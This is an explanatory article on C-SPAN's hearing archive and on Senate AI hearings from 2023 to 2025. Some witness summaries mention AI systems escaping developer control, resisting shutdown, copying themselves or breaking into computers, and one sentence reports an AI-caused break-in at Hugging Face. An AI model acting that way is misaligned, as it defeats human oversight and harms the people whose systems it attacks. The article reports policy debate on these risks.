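# C-SPAN's video archive of congressional hearings on artificial intelligence

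## How C-SPAN records and catalogs congressional hearings

C-SPAN, the Cable-Satellite Public Affairs Network, is a private nonprofit television network that shows the proceedings of the US Congress and other public events in full, without editing or commentary. The cable television industry created it in 1979, and it takes no government money. C-SPAN (2026) reported in November 2026 that its income came mainly from license fees that cable, satellite and streaming companies pay to carry its three channels, with a growing supplement from donations. Anyone can search and watch its recordings since 1987 for free in the online C-SPAN Video Library. They include Senate hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) with testimony from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic; the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio; and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner.

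At a hearing, a committee of Congress takes statements from witnesses and questions them. The chair and the senior member of the other party usually open with short statements. The witnesses, who have normally filed written testimony beforehand, then summarize it aloud, commonly in about five minutes each. Members question them in turn, also under a time limit, and a committee may hold more than one round. Afterwards, members can send the witnesses questions for the record, which the witnesses answer in writing. A camera in the room records only the spoken part. The written testimony and later answers are part of the official hearing record, which the committee publishes.

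### From Purdue University to the Video Library

In its first years C-SPAN kept few recordings because it reused most of its tapes. Robert Browning, a political science professor at Purdue University and the archive's founding director, reported in *The C-SPAN Video Archives* (2014) that only nine digitized tapes survive from 1979 and 56 from 1980. In 1986 Brian Lamb, C-SPAN's founder and a Purdue graduate, asked a group of Purdue faculty how they might use C-SPAN programs in teaching and research. They replied that scholars were unlikely to use the programs without an archive to organize and preserve them. The small network could not afford one, so Lamb suggested that Purdue build it.

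Purdue began recording in September 1987. It taped everything on the two channels C-SPAN then ran, 17,520 hours a year, of which roughly 8,000 were new. C-SPAN licensed the university to sell copies to educators, and those sales, with some subsidy, paid for the work. New university administrators were reluctant to support an archive that depended on tape sales, so C-SPAN took over the whole operation on July 1, 1998, but kept it in the Purdue Research Park.

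C-SPAN had more money for equipment and began recording digitally in 2002. Its staff then converted 87,000 older tapes, holding 120,000 hours of recordings, in about three years, using robots that loaded a hundred cassettes at a time. According to C-SPAN, the first version of the library went online in 2007 and was extended to all content in 2010. The library officially launched on March 19, 2010, the anniversary of the network's first telecast.

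Browning put the collection at more than 200,000 hours in 2014. By October 2017 it had passed 230,000, according to Purdue University's *Purdue announces new center for C-SPAN research* (2017). The Center for C-SPAN Scholarship & Engagement, which Purdue founded that year, gives a later, undated figure of over 288,000, and C-SPAN stated "over 300,000 hours" in November 2026. These figures are consistent with growth of about 8,000 hours a year, which would add about 72,000 hours to the 2017 total over nine years.

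Congressional hearings are a small part of C-SPAN's video archive. After thirty years, the collection held over 165,000 events, including 14,000 hearings, according to Cablefax's *C-SPAN Celebrates 30 Years of Its Video Library*. That is about one event in twelve, or fewer than 500 hearings a year. The archive was set up to keep what the network telecast, so it would not include committee sessions that C-SPAN did not air.

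### One hearing, step by step

A second article by Browning, *Creating an Online Television Archive, 1987–2013* (2014), describes how the system worked more than a decade ago, and some of the details below have probably changed. Suppose a Senate committee opened a three-hour hearing at 10:02 a.m. and C-SPAN3 carried it live.

Machines automatically recorded all three channels around the clock and cut the stream into files, each named by its network, date and starting time to the second. The archive kept one-hour files and also made five-minute files, which let a viewer play the opening statements about ten minutes after they began. It erased the short files once the long ones were ready. A second server made the same recordings in case the first failed. The naming rule dated from the VHS cassettes of 1987 and let anyone who knew when a live event had taken place find the video without a catalog.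 Because the recordings were divided by time rather than by event, the imaginary hearing would be spread across four of the one-hour files, with other programs before and after it.

The archive calls each catalog entry a "program," which usually means one complete event. C-SPAN's production system supplied a basic record with the program's name, identification number, network and airing time. A cataloger then opened a "contact sheet" of still images, one for every six seconds of video, and entered the hearing's start time in the database by clicking a button beneath the image where it began. The cataloger entered the end time the same way. The video player used these times to play the hearing continuously, even when the recording was split across files. If the hearing began two minutes into the first file, the player skipped those two minutes. Clicking on images prevented mistyped times,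 but a cataloger could still choose the wrong image and cut off the chair's first words.

C-SPAN repeats much of what it shows, so one hearing could have several airings of different lengths. The software warned the cataloger when a new airing was longer or shorter than the one on file, and staff checked by eye that the longest had become the master copy. This check was important in the tape years. Browning wrote that most of the archive's problems came from miscoded data, and that such errors mattered more in the early days, when staff deleted duplicate video. A hearing wrongly logged as a repeat could presumably have been lost for good, whereas after deletion stopped, a wrong code might only make the hearing hard to find.

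For most of the archive's history, people entered the rest of the record by hand. The fields were category, format, title, sponsoring organization (for a hearing, the committee), location, abstract, people and subject tags. The tags form a hierarchy that a librarian drew up in the first year from Library of Congress subject headings. In a sample record that Browning printed, a presidential news conference is filed under courts and judicial process, then crime, then gun control. These fields let users find every program of one committee, every appearance by one person or everything filed under one subject. By 2013 the database linked 115,000 people to 170,000 programs through 700,000 connections.

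At that volume some entries will be wrong. The sample record, at least as printed, dates President Obama's news conference to January 13, 2013, a day before he held it. The archive built in several safeguards against errors. Catalogers picked repeat speakers from a list instead of retyping their names, and the screen listed the members of whichever committee was sitting. A saved photograph of each person helped catalogers tell namesakes apart. Biographies were dated so that the program showed the post a speaker held at the time, which is useful for witnesses who later change employers. If a cataloger still chose the wrong namesake, the testimony would appear under the wrong person. A forgotten name or tag is arguably worse for a researcher, because the hearing is then missing from the search results and nothing on the screen indicates the gap.

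The next layer was the speaker index, which takes a viewer to each person's turn to speak within a program. C-SPAN made electronic records of speakers while recording an event, and the archive matched them to the video. A researcher could then go straight to one witness in a four-hour hearing. Browning said this applied to "a large number of new programs", which leaves out many older ones. If an entry is matched to the wrong point in the video, the viewer lands in the previous speaker's turn. A brief interruption may have no entry.

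Since 1994, the archive has also saved the closed captions carried in the television signal and recorded the time of every word. Users can search for a phrase and go to the moment in the video where it occurs, and the speaker index helps establish who said it. The method is fast enough that the library had keyword-searchable video of Joe Biden's inauguration on January 20, 2021, the same day, as Price reported in *C-SPAN Video Library Provides Keyword Searchable Video of Presidential Inauguration* (2021).

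However, captions for live television are made quickly and are least accurate on unfamiliar names and technical terms, which are common in AI hearings. If the captioner mishears a company's name, a search for the correct spelling will miss the passage, so an empty result is poor evidence that nobody said the name. The archive linked White House transcripts to videos of presidential events, and committee transcripts to videos of significant hearings when the committee had released them. Users could search those transcripts, but for other hearings they had to rely on the captions.

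### Changes since 2014

The best-documented change is in how C-SPAN identifies speakers. Two or three indexers had done this by hand, with about an hour of labor for each hour of video, and could cover only about half of the footage, according to a summary of Amazon Web Services' *C-SPAN achieves fast, accurate facial-recognition indexing of video archives*. C-SPAN then adopted Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. Its system uploaded a screenshot every six seconds, the same interval as on the old contact sheets, and compared the faces with a collection of images of 97,000 people. It accepted only matches with at least 96 percent confidence and detected camera cuts to reduce duplicates. The labor fell to about 20 minutes per hour of video.

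In an Amazon slide presentation, *AWS Machine Learning in Media & Entertainment*, Morrison (2018) credited the system with saving about 9,000 hours of manual work a year. But saving 40 minutes on each of about 8,000 hours of new programming would total only about 5,300 hours. Amazon may have also counted older programs, or compared the system with the staff needed for full coverage. Morrison also listed all content as already tagged, whereas in the case study, complete indexing of live material was still to come. Both accounts come from Amazon, which sold the service, and neither shows that C-SPAN still uses it in 2026.

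Face recognition software confuses people who look alike, whereas a cataloger working from names confuses people who share a name. The software also cannot identify anyone missing from its collection, so a first-time witness from a young company remains unidentified until a person adds a picture. The face on screen is not always the speaker's, because the director may cut to a listening senator during a long answer. An index built from faces alone would then record the senator.

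It is less clear whether AI has also replaced the captions. The Vanderbilt Television News Archive, a university collection of news broadcasts begun in 1968, has transcribed all its holdings with a custom language model. *Responsible AI at the Vanderbilt Television News Archive* (Anderson and Duran, 2024) describes the work and lists the misidentification of people among the ethical problems encountered. C-SPAN does not appear to have announced anything comparable, and until it does, it is safer to assume that word searches of its library use captions.

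### Who pays for the archive

C-SPAN operates the archive and, as Purdue University stated in 2017, funds it entirely. The archive therefore depends on the network's income, which has shrunk. Distributors pay about 87 cents a year for each subscriber, according to Bauder (2025), in *C-Span strikes deal to air on YouTube TV, Hulu's live TV feed*. C-SPAN reached about 100 million homes at its peak around 2015. By 2025 only about 70 million American homes still paid for television, and roughly 20 million of those used internet services such as YouTube TV and Hulu, which did not carry the network. C-SPAN's revenue fell 29 percent, from nearly $64 million in 2019 to $45.4 million in 2023. The network also cut staff and, for the first time, offered buyouts to long-serving employees, according to Next TV's *C-SPAN Offers Buyouts to 100-Plus Staffers*.

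Congress had a stake in the dispute because its members stood to lose airtime. In the spring of 2025 it passed a resolution calling on Alphabet and Disney, the owners of YouTube TV and Hulu, to carry C-SPAN. Both agreed in September, at the same fee that cable companies pay. C-SPAN (2025) announced that YouTube would also sponsor its coverage of the country's 250th anniversary. Hulu called its deal a "multi-year distribution agreement", according to TheWrap's *C-SPAN Makes Its Way to YouTube TV, Hulu After Extensive Lobbying*. If the deals brought in all 20 million missing homes, they would add about $17 million a year, close to the amount lost between 2019 and 2023. The real gain is probably smaller because some of those homes use other services, and the deals do not prevent further cable cancellations.

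C-SPAN has turned to donors. It has had individual supporters since April 2023, and in August 2026 it appointed Adele Hixon-Day, a former Smithsonian Institution fundraiser, to the new post of chief development officer. She is to raise money for several purposes, including preserving and modernizing the video archive, as Demenchuk reported in *Adele Hixon-Day Joins C-SPAN as Chief Development Officer* (2026).

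Demenchuk's *C-SPAN Adds Five New Board Members* (2026) reported on December 3, 2026 that C-SPAN had added five directors. Three run cable businesses, at Comcast, Mediacom and Midco. The other two, Michael Powell and Anita McBride, joined as independent directors. C-SPAN's chief executive, Sam Feist, linked the appointments to strengthening the network's "financial foundation". McBride was chief of staff to First Lady Laura Bush. Powell once chaired the Federal Communications Commission and later led the cable industry's trade association from 2011 until 2025, so he has only fairly recently become independent of the companies that provide most of C-SPAN's funding. Six directors from cable companies are leaving, and Pat Esser, the retired head of Cox Communications, still chairs the board.

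## The two Senate hearings of 2023 on AI regulation

In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a series of hearings on how Congress should regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The May 16 witnesses were Sam Altman; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had founded AI companies and become a critic of the industry. The July 25 witnesses were Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

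Senators of both parties compared AI with social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. Several regretted the effects of Section 230, a law that protects online platforms from most lawsuits over what their users post. All six witnesses wanted new federal rules for AI, but they disagreed about whether the rules should apply to AI models or to particular uses of them, whether the government needed a new agency, and how quickly it had to act.

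### May 16: licenses, safety reviews and rules for uses

Blumenthal began by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice, warning about technology that outpaces regulation. He then revealed that voice-cloning software trained on his Senate speeches had produced the audio, and that ChatGPT had written the words when asked how he would open the hearing. He asked what would have happened if the same voice had endorsed a Ukrainian surrender. The published hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains the words and a note that the audio was AI-generated. Readers can use it to judge how well ChatGPT imitated Blumenthal's opinions, but they need the video to compare the cloned voice with his real one, which he begins using seconds after the recording ends.

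Altman proposed that the government license the most powerful AI models, and gave details when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". According to the rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Altman wanted a new agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. Models would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would check the results.

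He based his case for licenses on future systems. He told the subcommittee that the benefits of OpenAI's existing tools far outweighed their risks. When Senator Mazie Hirono objected that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without a licensing scheme, he agreed. He said licensing was for the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a very wide range of tasks. He did not know how long that would take.

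Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered. Altman said the easier way was to set a threshold for the amount of computing used to make a model, which regulators would have to revise as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as changing people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers would fall below the threshold and face lighter rules. Developers can measure computing in advance, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A capability threshold addresses the danger more directly but requires a reliable test for the capability.

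Marcus supported an agency and went further, proposing a review before release that he compared to the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs. A company wanting to offer a system to 100 million people would first have to show outside scientists that its benefits outweighed its harms. An agency would keep monitoring the system after release and could recall it. He also wanted public funding for research into AI that can reason about whether its own actions are harmful. Developers were teaching models to refuse requests by collecting labeled examples of harm, and he thought such examples could never cover every form of harm.

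He gave two main reasons for involving independent scientists. One was money. OpenAI had been founded to benefit humanity without the need for a financial return, he said, but seven years later it was largely beholden to Microsoft. The other reason was technical. If a test question was in a model's training data, the model may answer correctly only because it memorized the answer, so outsiders who do not know what is in the data cannot tell how well the model will handle something new.

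Altman and Marcus both endorsed safety tests and outside audits, but they disagreed about what a company can learn by releasing a product. When Senator Christopher Coons asked how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough, Altman described more than six months of testing GPT-4, then the company's newest model. He also argued for releasing systems while they are still weak, so that people and institutions can find their limits and work out what rules they need. He said that building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly. Marcus thought that early releases had already created hazards nobody had reviewed. About a month after GPT-4 came out, OpenAI released plugins for ChatGPT, and other developers soon built Auto-GPT, a program that could use the internet and write code with little supervision. The example supports both of them to some extent. Pre-release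 tests would probably have missed a program that did not yet exist, but a reviewer could have asked what the plugins would make possible.

Montgomery wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models themselves. IBM favored "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the uses that put people at most risk. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system and, for high-risk uses, assess the effects and test for bias. The approach resembled the European Union's AI Act, then in preparation. She reasoned that AI is a tool with many purposes and that most of the danger arises where it affects people. Regulators already had authority in their own fields, and she did not want to delay action on present harms while Congress set up a new body.

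Senator Lindsey Graham pressed Montgomery hardest. Altman and Marcus had just agreed with him that an agency should issue licenses, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does for power plants. Montgomery answered that she had "some nuances". Graham interrupted her repeatedly until she said she did not think a new agency was needed. When he then asked about licenses, she replied that some tools might require one. In a transcript, the exchange is a series of broken sentences, but the video shows how much time she had to answer and whether she was evading the question or could not finish.

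Coons and Hirono made more substantial objections. Coons said that existing agencies lacked money and many of the legal powers they would need. Hirono observed that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud, so it would be hard to assign to one category of use. This is a serious problem for IBM's approach, which suits a system sold to screen job applicants better than a general chatbot whose purpose changes with every request. A licensing agency would have the opposite weakness, because a harmless-looking model below its threshold could still be used to deny someone a loan unfairly.

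Senators also raised the risks AI poses to elections. Amy Klobuchar said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the tweet directed voters to a made-up address on Elm Street. Hawley cited research in which language models trained on particular news sources predicted survey answers, and asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to influence voters. Altman called manipulation one of his greatest concerns. He and Montgomery both wanted people to know when they were talking to an AI or looking at its output.

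Altman said that Section 230 was the wrong framework for AI liability but did not offer a replacement. Marcus drew the most important legal distinction, between reproducing someone else's content and generating new content. Montgomery wanted protection from lawsuits to depend on whether a company had taken reasonable care. By the July hearing, Blumenthal and Hawley had introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection.

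In one revealing unscripted exchange, Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Marcus then told the subcommittee that he did not believe unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had not said what was. Altman replied only after this that the industry could cause significant harm to the world, and that if the technology went wrong it could go "quite wrong". Bengio repeated this line in July but changed the wording to "terribly wrong".

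Marcus made the longest-range forecast of the day. He suggested, loosely, that AGI might be 50 years away, around 2073, and said that it would then replace a large share of human jobs. It is too early to judge the forecast, although progress since 2023 makes 50 years look long.

Altman and Marcus also both wanted some form of international oversight. Marcus suggested a neutral research body modeled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Altman cited the International Atomic Energy Agency and argued that the United States had unusual leverage because it had power over the few companies that could make the necessary chips. Two years later his emphasis had changed, and he warned senators against rules that would slow American companies (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.*).

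Several of Altman's answers are not in the video because he promised to give them later. He told Ossoff that he would rather not list dangerous capabilities "off the cuff", and he offered to send Kennedy more detail on safety tests. The published record includes all three witnesses' written answers to questions for the record.

### July 25: how soon, and what to do first

Five senators attended in July, compared with thirteen in May, so Blumenthal and Hawley had time for long follow-up questions. The July hearing ran from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m., according to its published record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), which has the same main title as the May volume. A complete recording should therefore last about two and a quarter hours. By July, Blumenthal had decided that the country needed a regulatory agency, and he wanted it to research countermeasures as well as enforce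 rules.

Amodei sorted the risks by when they would arrive. Bias, invasions of privacy and misinformation were already present. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it on a large scale. In the long term, autonomous systems might escape human control and, in the extreme case, threaten humanity. He concentrated on the medium-term risks because they were severe and left little time to prepare, whereas the long-term risks were too abstract to make policy about directly.

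Amodei based his timetable on the pace of computing. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) proposed measuring an AI system's power roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the effectiveness of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together these rates imply that power grows roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, or about 30- to 400-fold over two years. This growth explains why he told Congress to write rules for the technology of 2025 or 2026. The calculation does not show which abilities the extra computing will produce.

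Amodei based his warning about biological weapons on a separate study, in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts spent six months examining the steps in making such weapons that require specialist knowledge not found in textbooks or through Google. The difficulty of getting that knowledge is one of the things that prevents attacks. The study found that existing AI systems could fill in some of the steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them within two to three years if developers did not add safeguards, which would enable many more people to carry out a large-scale attack.

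The public could not check this evidence because Amodei described the findings only in very general terms and offered senators a private briefing, which is understandable given the subject. His prediction that models would go from giving partial help to giving complete help was also a judgment, made by a company whose own models were part of the problem. Near the end of the hearing, in answer to Hawley, he was more specific about timing than in his prepared statements, saying he would "really target 2025, 2026", with some chance of 2024.

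In May 2025, within the period covered by Amodei's forecast, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological and similar weapons. This partly supports the forecast, since Anthropic had not established that the model could provide such help. The absence of an attack would not refute the forecast, because Amodei was warning about what would become possible without safeguards.

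He made three recommendations, each meant to support the others:

- The United States should secure the supply chain for AI, from chipmaking equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, which thieves could copy. A secure lead over rival countries would give it time to impose strict rules on its own companies.
- New models should have to pass safety tests during training and before release, with threats to national security tested first.
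- The government should pay for research on measurement, because nobody yet knew how to find all of a model's dangerous behaviors without releasing it widely. Without good tests, he said, regulation would be a rubber stamp.

Amodei admitted in his written testimony that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and wrote that this "may be a necessary outcome". He left this admission out of his opening statement. Unlike Altman, he had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones wider powers, provided that the government acted quickly.

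Hawley followed up on the supply-chain proposal by asking what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei replied that a very large share of chips passed through Taiwan at some point. He thought moving production to the United States would take five to seven years, and he expected the dangerous applications to arrive sooner. That period ends between 2028 and 2030, so it is too early to judge the estimate.

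Hawley pressed Amodei harder about Google, which had invested in Anthropic. Amodei did not remember the size of the stake, guessed that it was in the low double digits, and accepted as "broadly correct" a press figure of $300 million for at least 10 percent. He said that Anthropic's model Claude was not being built into Google Search at the time, but that he could not speak to future plans. Senator Marsha Blackburn later remarked that he had seemed "a little aggravated" by Hawley's questions. Readers cannot tell from the transcript whether she was right, but viewers can judge from the video.

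Bengio gave a wider range for the arrival of human-level AI, meaning systems at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wrote that he had previously expected it in a few decades to a century but now thought a few years to a couple of decades was plausible. Familiar methods had produced unexpectedly large gains when developers combined them with more data and computing. He believed AI still lacked some aspects of reasoning but researchers could be close to a breakthrough. Superhuman systems would probably soon follow human-level AI, because computers can copy programs exactly and learn from many sources at once. He worried most that human-level AI could arrive in about five years, because laws and international agreements would probably take longer.

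Blumenthal summed up these estimates by saying that all three witnesses agreed superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio corrected him, repeating that it might take a couple of decades because nobody can predict research. Bengio's five-year estimate runs to mid-2028 and his longer one into the 2040s, so neither period has ended. During Donald Trump's second presidency, The Independent reported that Bengio expected major risks within five to ten years but thought people should prepare in case they came within three.

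Bengio warned about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its designers intended. He compared giving a system a goal to writing a contract. Nobody can list every circumstance, so the other party can obey the letter of the contract and still defeat its purpose. A capable system might also resist being switched off, because it could not then complete its task. He said governments could reduce the danger by acting on four factors: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world.

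He asked for internationally coordinated licensing and independent audits, far more research on safety, and work on defenses against AI systems that escape control or serve criminals. He wanted several secure laboratories in different countries to do the defensive work under joint oversight. He did not want one country to control a superhuman AI, in case its government stopped being democratic. He estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely, but he did not explain the calculation to the subcommittee. The figure is best read as an expression of his confidence in regulation.

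Russell made the most concrete proposals. He said people should have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine, and no algorithm should be able to decide to kill a human being. He wanted a compulsory shutdown of any system that breaks into other computers or copies itself. If a system breaks the rules, whether by defaming a real person or by helping terrorists make biological weapons, he said regulators should remove it from the market. He also thought an agency was unavoidable, because he expected AI eventually to account for most of the country's economic output.

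The proposal to remove systems was about companies' incentives. Russell estimated that $10 billion a month was going into companies trying to build AGI, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. No public safety program could match that, but a company that could not sell its product again until it proved the violation would never recur would have to spend its own money on understanding how the product works. Russell anticipated the objection that language models have no notion of truth and cannot meet such a standard, and called it "no excuse". But applying his rule strictly might have taken every chatbot of 2023 off the market, since, as he said himself, their internal workings were a mystery.

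Blumenthal objected that consumers often ignore recalls, as he had seen when he was a state attorney general. How hard an AI model is to recall depends on how the company distributes it. Amodei explained that a developer running a model on its own servers can change it or cut off a user, but loses that control once it publishes the model for anyone to download. He considered the models published by then fairly low in risk but worried about later, larger ones. Bengio wanted governments to stop companies from releasing more large models in this way. Altman had been more protective of open-source developers in May, though he too favored licensing the most capable systems.

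Witnesses at the July hearing sometimes showed agreement by nodding. When Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report serious AI failures, as airlines report accidents, the official transcript has a bracketed note that the witnesses nodded, followed by Bengio's "Absolutely". Earlier, Blumenthal had said he hoped they would support letting individuals sue AI companies. The transcript has no reply or bracketed note for that exchange, only Blumenthal's remark that he could see "nodding heads, for the record". The video may show whether all three witnesses nodded.

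## The 2024 hearing of former insiders and the testimony since

The witnesses of May and July 2023 were company executives and academics. On September 17, 2024, the same subcommittee heard from four former technology company insiders who had become critical of those companies. Hawley said that the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying. The hearing was the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, according to a press release on Publicnow (2024).

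Helen Toner served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023. William Saunders spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff before resigning in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, started Google's Ethical AI team, and David Evan Harris worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. All four testified under oath. No company representative was on the panel to answer them, so their agreement is weaker evidence about the industry than their accounts of particular events.

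### What the witnesses had seen

Saunders made the most specific first-hand allegation. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not say that anyone had done so. According to Hendrix's transcript, he said at the hearing that this was partly because OpenAI wanted to maintain "research velocity" and was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that would slow its researchers down.

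Saunders also said that OpenAI told customers when it expected to ship a product, and employees then had to fit the safety work into the time that remained. He had belonged to the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had asked to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than their human supervisors. The team no longer existed by the time he testified. He said its leaders and many of its researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

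When Saunders left OpenAI, he found that the company gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticize it. Anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity, and those who signed could not tell others that the agreement existed.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied to the hearing, but it had answered similar complaints from lawmakers that summer. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that the company would no longer enforce non-disparagement agreements against current and former employees, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers' concerns*. Kwon also pointed to a new safety and security committee. On August 1 Altman restated a commitment to devote at least 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety "across the entire company", NDTV reported. The promise about the agreements addressed one of Saunders's complaints. The computing pledge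 is harder to compare with his testimony, because he complained about the treatment of one team and the pledge covered all safety work.

Toner could say less about what she had seen because she still had confidentiality obligations to OpenAI. Blumenthal asked her to explain a sentence in her written testimony about "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She answered with two cases that the press had already reported. In the first, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the joint deployment safety board that it and OpenAI had set up to review products. In the second, which took place after Toner had left, OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before a Google event, and people inside the company worried that it had not fully carried out its safety commitments.

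Hawley then read out Altman's 2023 assurances to the subcommittee that, before releasing any new system, OpenAI tests it extensively, brings in outside experts and puts monitoring in place. He asked whether this was accurate. Toner replied that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, but she questioned how much testing was enough and who decided. A safety team might help to design a product from the start, or might receive it only a couple of weeks before launch. Altman's description would fit both cases, so it could be true without telling senators whether the testing was adequate.

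Mitchell and Harris had seen the same incentives at other companies. Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, wrote that Google's system of raises and promotions pushed employees to launch as much as possible. Work that prevents harm has no visible result, and as she put it, "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She told the senators that people who work on safety therefore rise more slowly, so fewer of them reach positions where they could change the company's habits. Harris remembered an acquaintance at Facebook who avoided teams like his because their members had nothing to show in a performance review except that something had not happened.

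Mitchell found a partial way around the problem. Because Google rewarded launches, she and her colleagues created "model cards" that they could launch. These documents describe what a model is meant for and how well it works for different groups of people, and they have since become common across the industry.

Harris spoke mainly about voluntary promises. In 2018 Facebook decided to show users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, said that TikTok filled the gap, and that Facebook and Instagram later returned to short videos to win back their audience. TikTok also succeeded for other reasons, so the case may not prove as much as he thought.

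Harris's other, stronger example concerned AI image generators. In December 2023 Stanford researchers reported that data used to train them contained images of child sexual abuse. Several AI companies signed principles on preventing such material. According to Harris, nobody made a serious effort to take down the affected models until a few weeks before the hearing, when the company Runway removed its copy of one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Harris had just contacted the companies for an article but did not know whether that had prompted the removal. Other copies were still available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, where Mitchell then worked. Mitchell, testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known this and offered to follow up.

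Harris had also helped draft AI bills in California, and he described how lobbyists there weakened legislation late in the process by replacing "shall" with "may", which made compliance optional. He attached to his testimony a list of AI executives who had called for regulation, including Altman and Amodei, and warned senators that such people often "do not want *that* regulation".

### What they predicted and what they asked for

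In his written testimony, Saunders thought it plausible that a company could build AGI "in as little as three years", that is, by September 2027. When Blumenthal invited predictions at the end of the hearing, Saunders put the chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years at 10 percent or more, and added that it would probably take longer. Quoting only the written testimony would make him sound more certain than he was.

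He had also warned that AGI might carry out cyberattacks on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026). The incident supports his concern about what such systems can do without human direction, although it was far from the catastrophe he feared.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) said that the biggest gap between AI insiders and everyone else concerned AGI. She said that people in public debate often dismissed it as science fiction or marketing, while the leading companies treated it as a serious goal. Many of their employees expected to reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some in one to three. Many of the same people thought that success could be extremely dangerous. Toner made no forecast of her own. Blumenthal, in his opening statement, had presented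 the shortest of these estimates as "the latest prediction", much as he had shortened the witnesses' timelines in July 2023.

Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for an AI system to have human-level intelligence, and preferred models built for specific tasks, which developers can test more rigorously. Harris, who had worked on more immediate problems such as bias and faked videos, had attended conferences with researchers who feared that AI would wipe out humanity. He found that they wanted almost the same laws as he did.

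Those laws included independent testing or audits, more disclosure by companies and protection for whistleblowers. Saunders asked for a clear point of contact in the government and for legal protection for reporting suspected dangers to society as well as suspected crimes. Toner explained that the broader protection was needed because whistleblower laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and so few rules applied to AI that a company could do something alarming without breaking any law. An employee would then have to guess whether the problem counted as, say, a financial matter that the securities regulator would cover.

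The witnesses were less united on licensing, which Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed in a September 2023 framework along with an independent oversight body and legal liability for AI companies. Harris explicitly backed licensing. When Senator Kennedy asked what good a license would do, Harris compared AI developers to doctors and lawyers, who lose the right to practice if they violate their profession's code. Toner's six proposals did not include licenses for AI developers, although she suggested that a federal authority might license auditors. Saunders wanted requirements that are written in advance, so that companies know what they will have to meet, but that take effect only when tests find a dangerous capability.

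Blumenthal also asked about the common objection that regulation would slow innovation and help China. Toner granted that badly designed rules could do this, but pointed out that banks invented better card security after the law made them pay for fraudulent use of credit cards. She also thought China was far from overtaking the United States, given that it was already regulating AI, had economic troubles and had limited access to advanced chips. Saunders, who had complained about OpenAI's security, argued that a lead is worth little if another country can steal the models.

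### Altman in 2023 and in 2025

An archive of testimony lets a reader compare what one person told Congress at different times. On May 8, 2025, two years after proposing a licensing agency, Altman testified at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on "Winning the AI Race". Lima-Strong (2025), who published a transcript, described a "notable shift in posture" since 2023.

| Question | May 16, 2023 | May 8, 2025 |
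|---|---|---|
| Should developers have to show that a model is safe before release? | Yes, above a threshold of capability, with a license that the government could revoke | A requirement to vet systems before release would be "disastrous" |
| Who should set the standards? | A new agency, with independent experts checking the results | Standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, might help, but "I don't think we need it" |
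| What should regulation achieve? | Prevent serious harm from much more powerful systems | "Sensible regulation that does not slow us down" |

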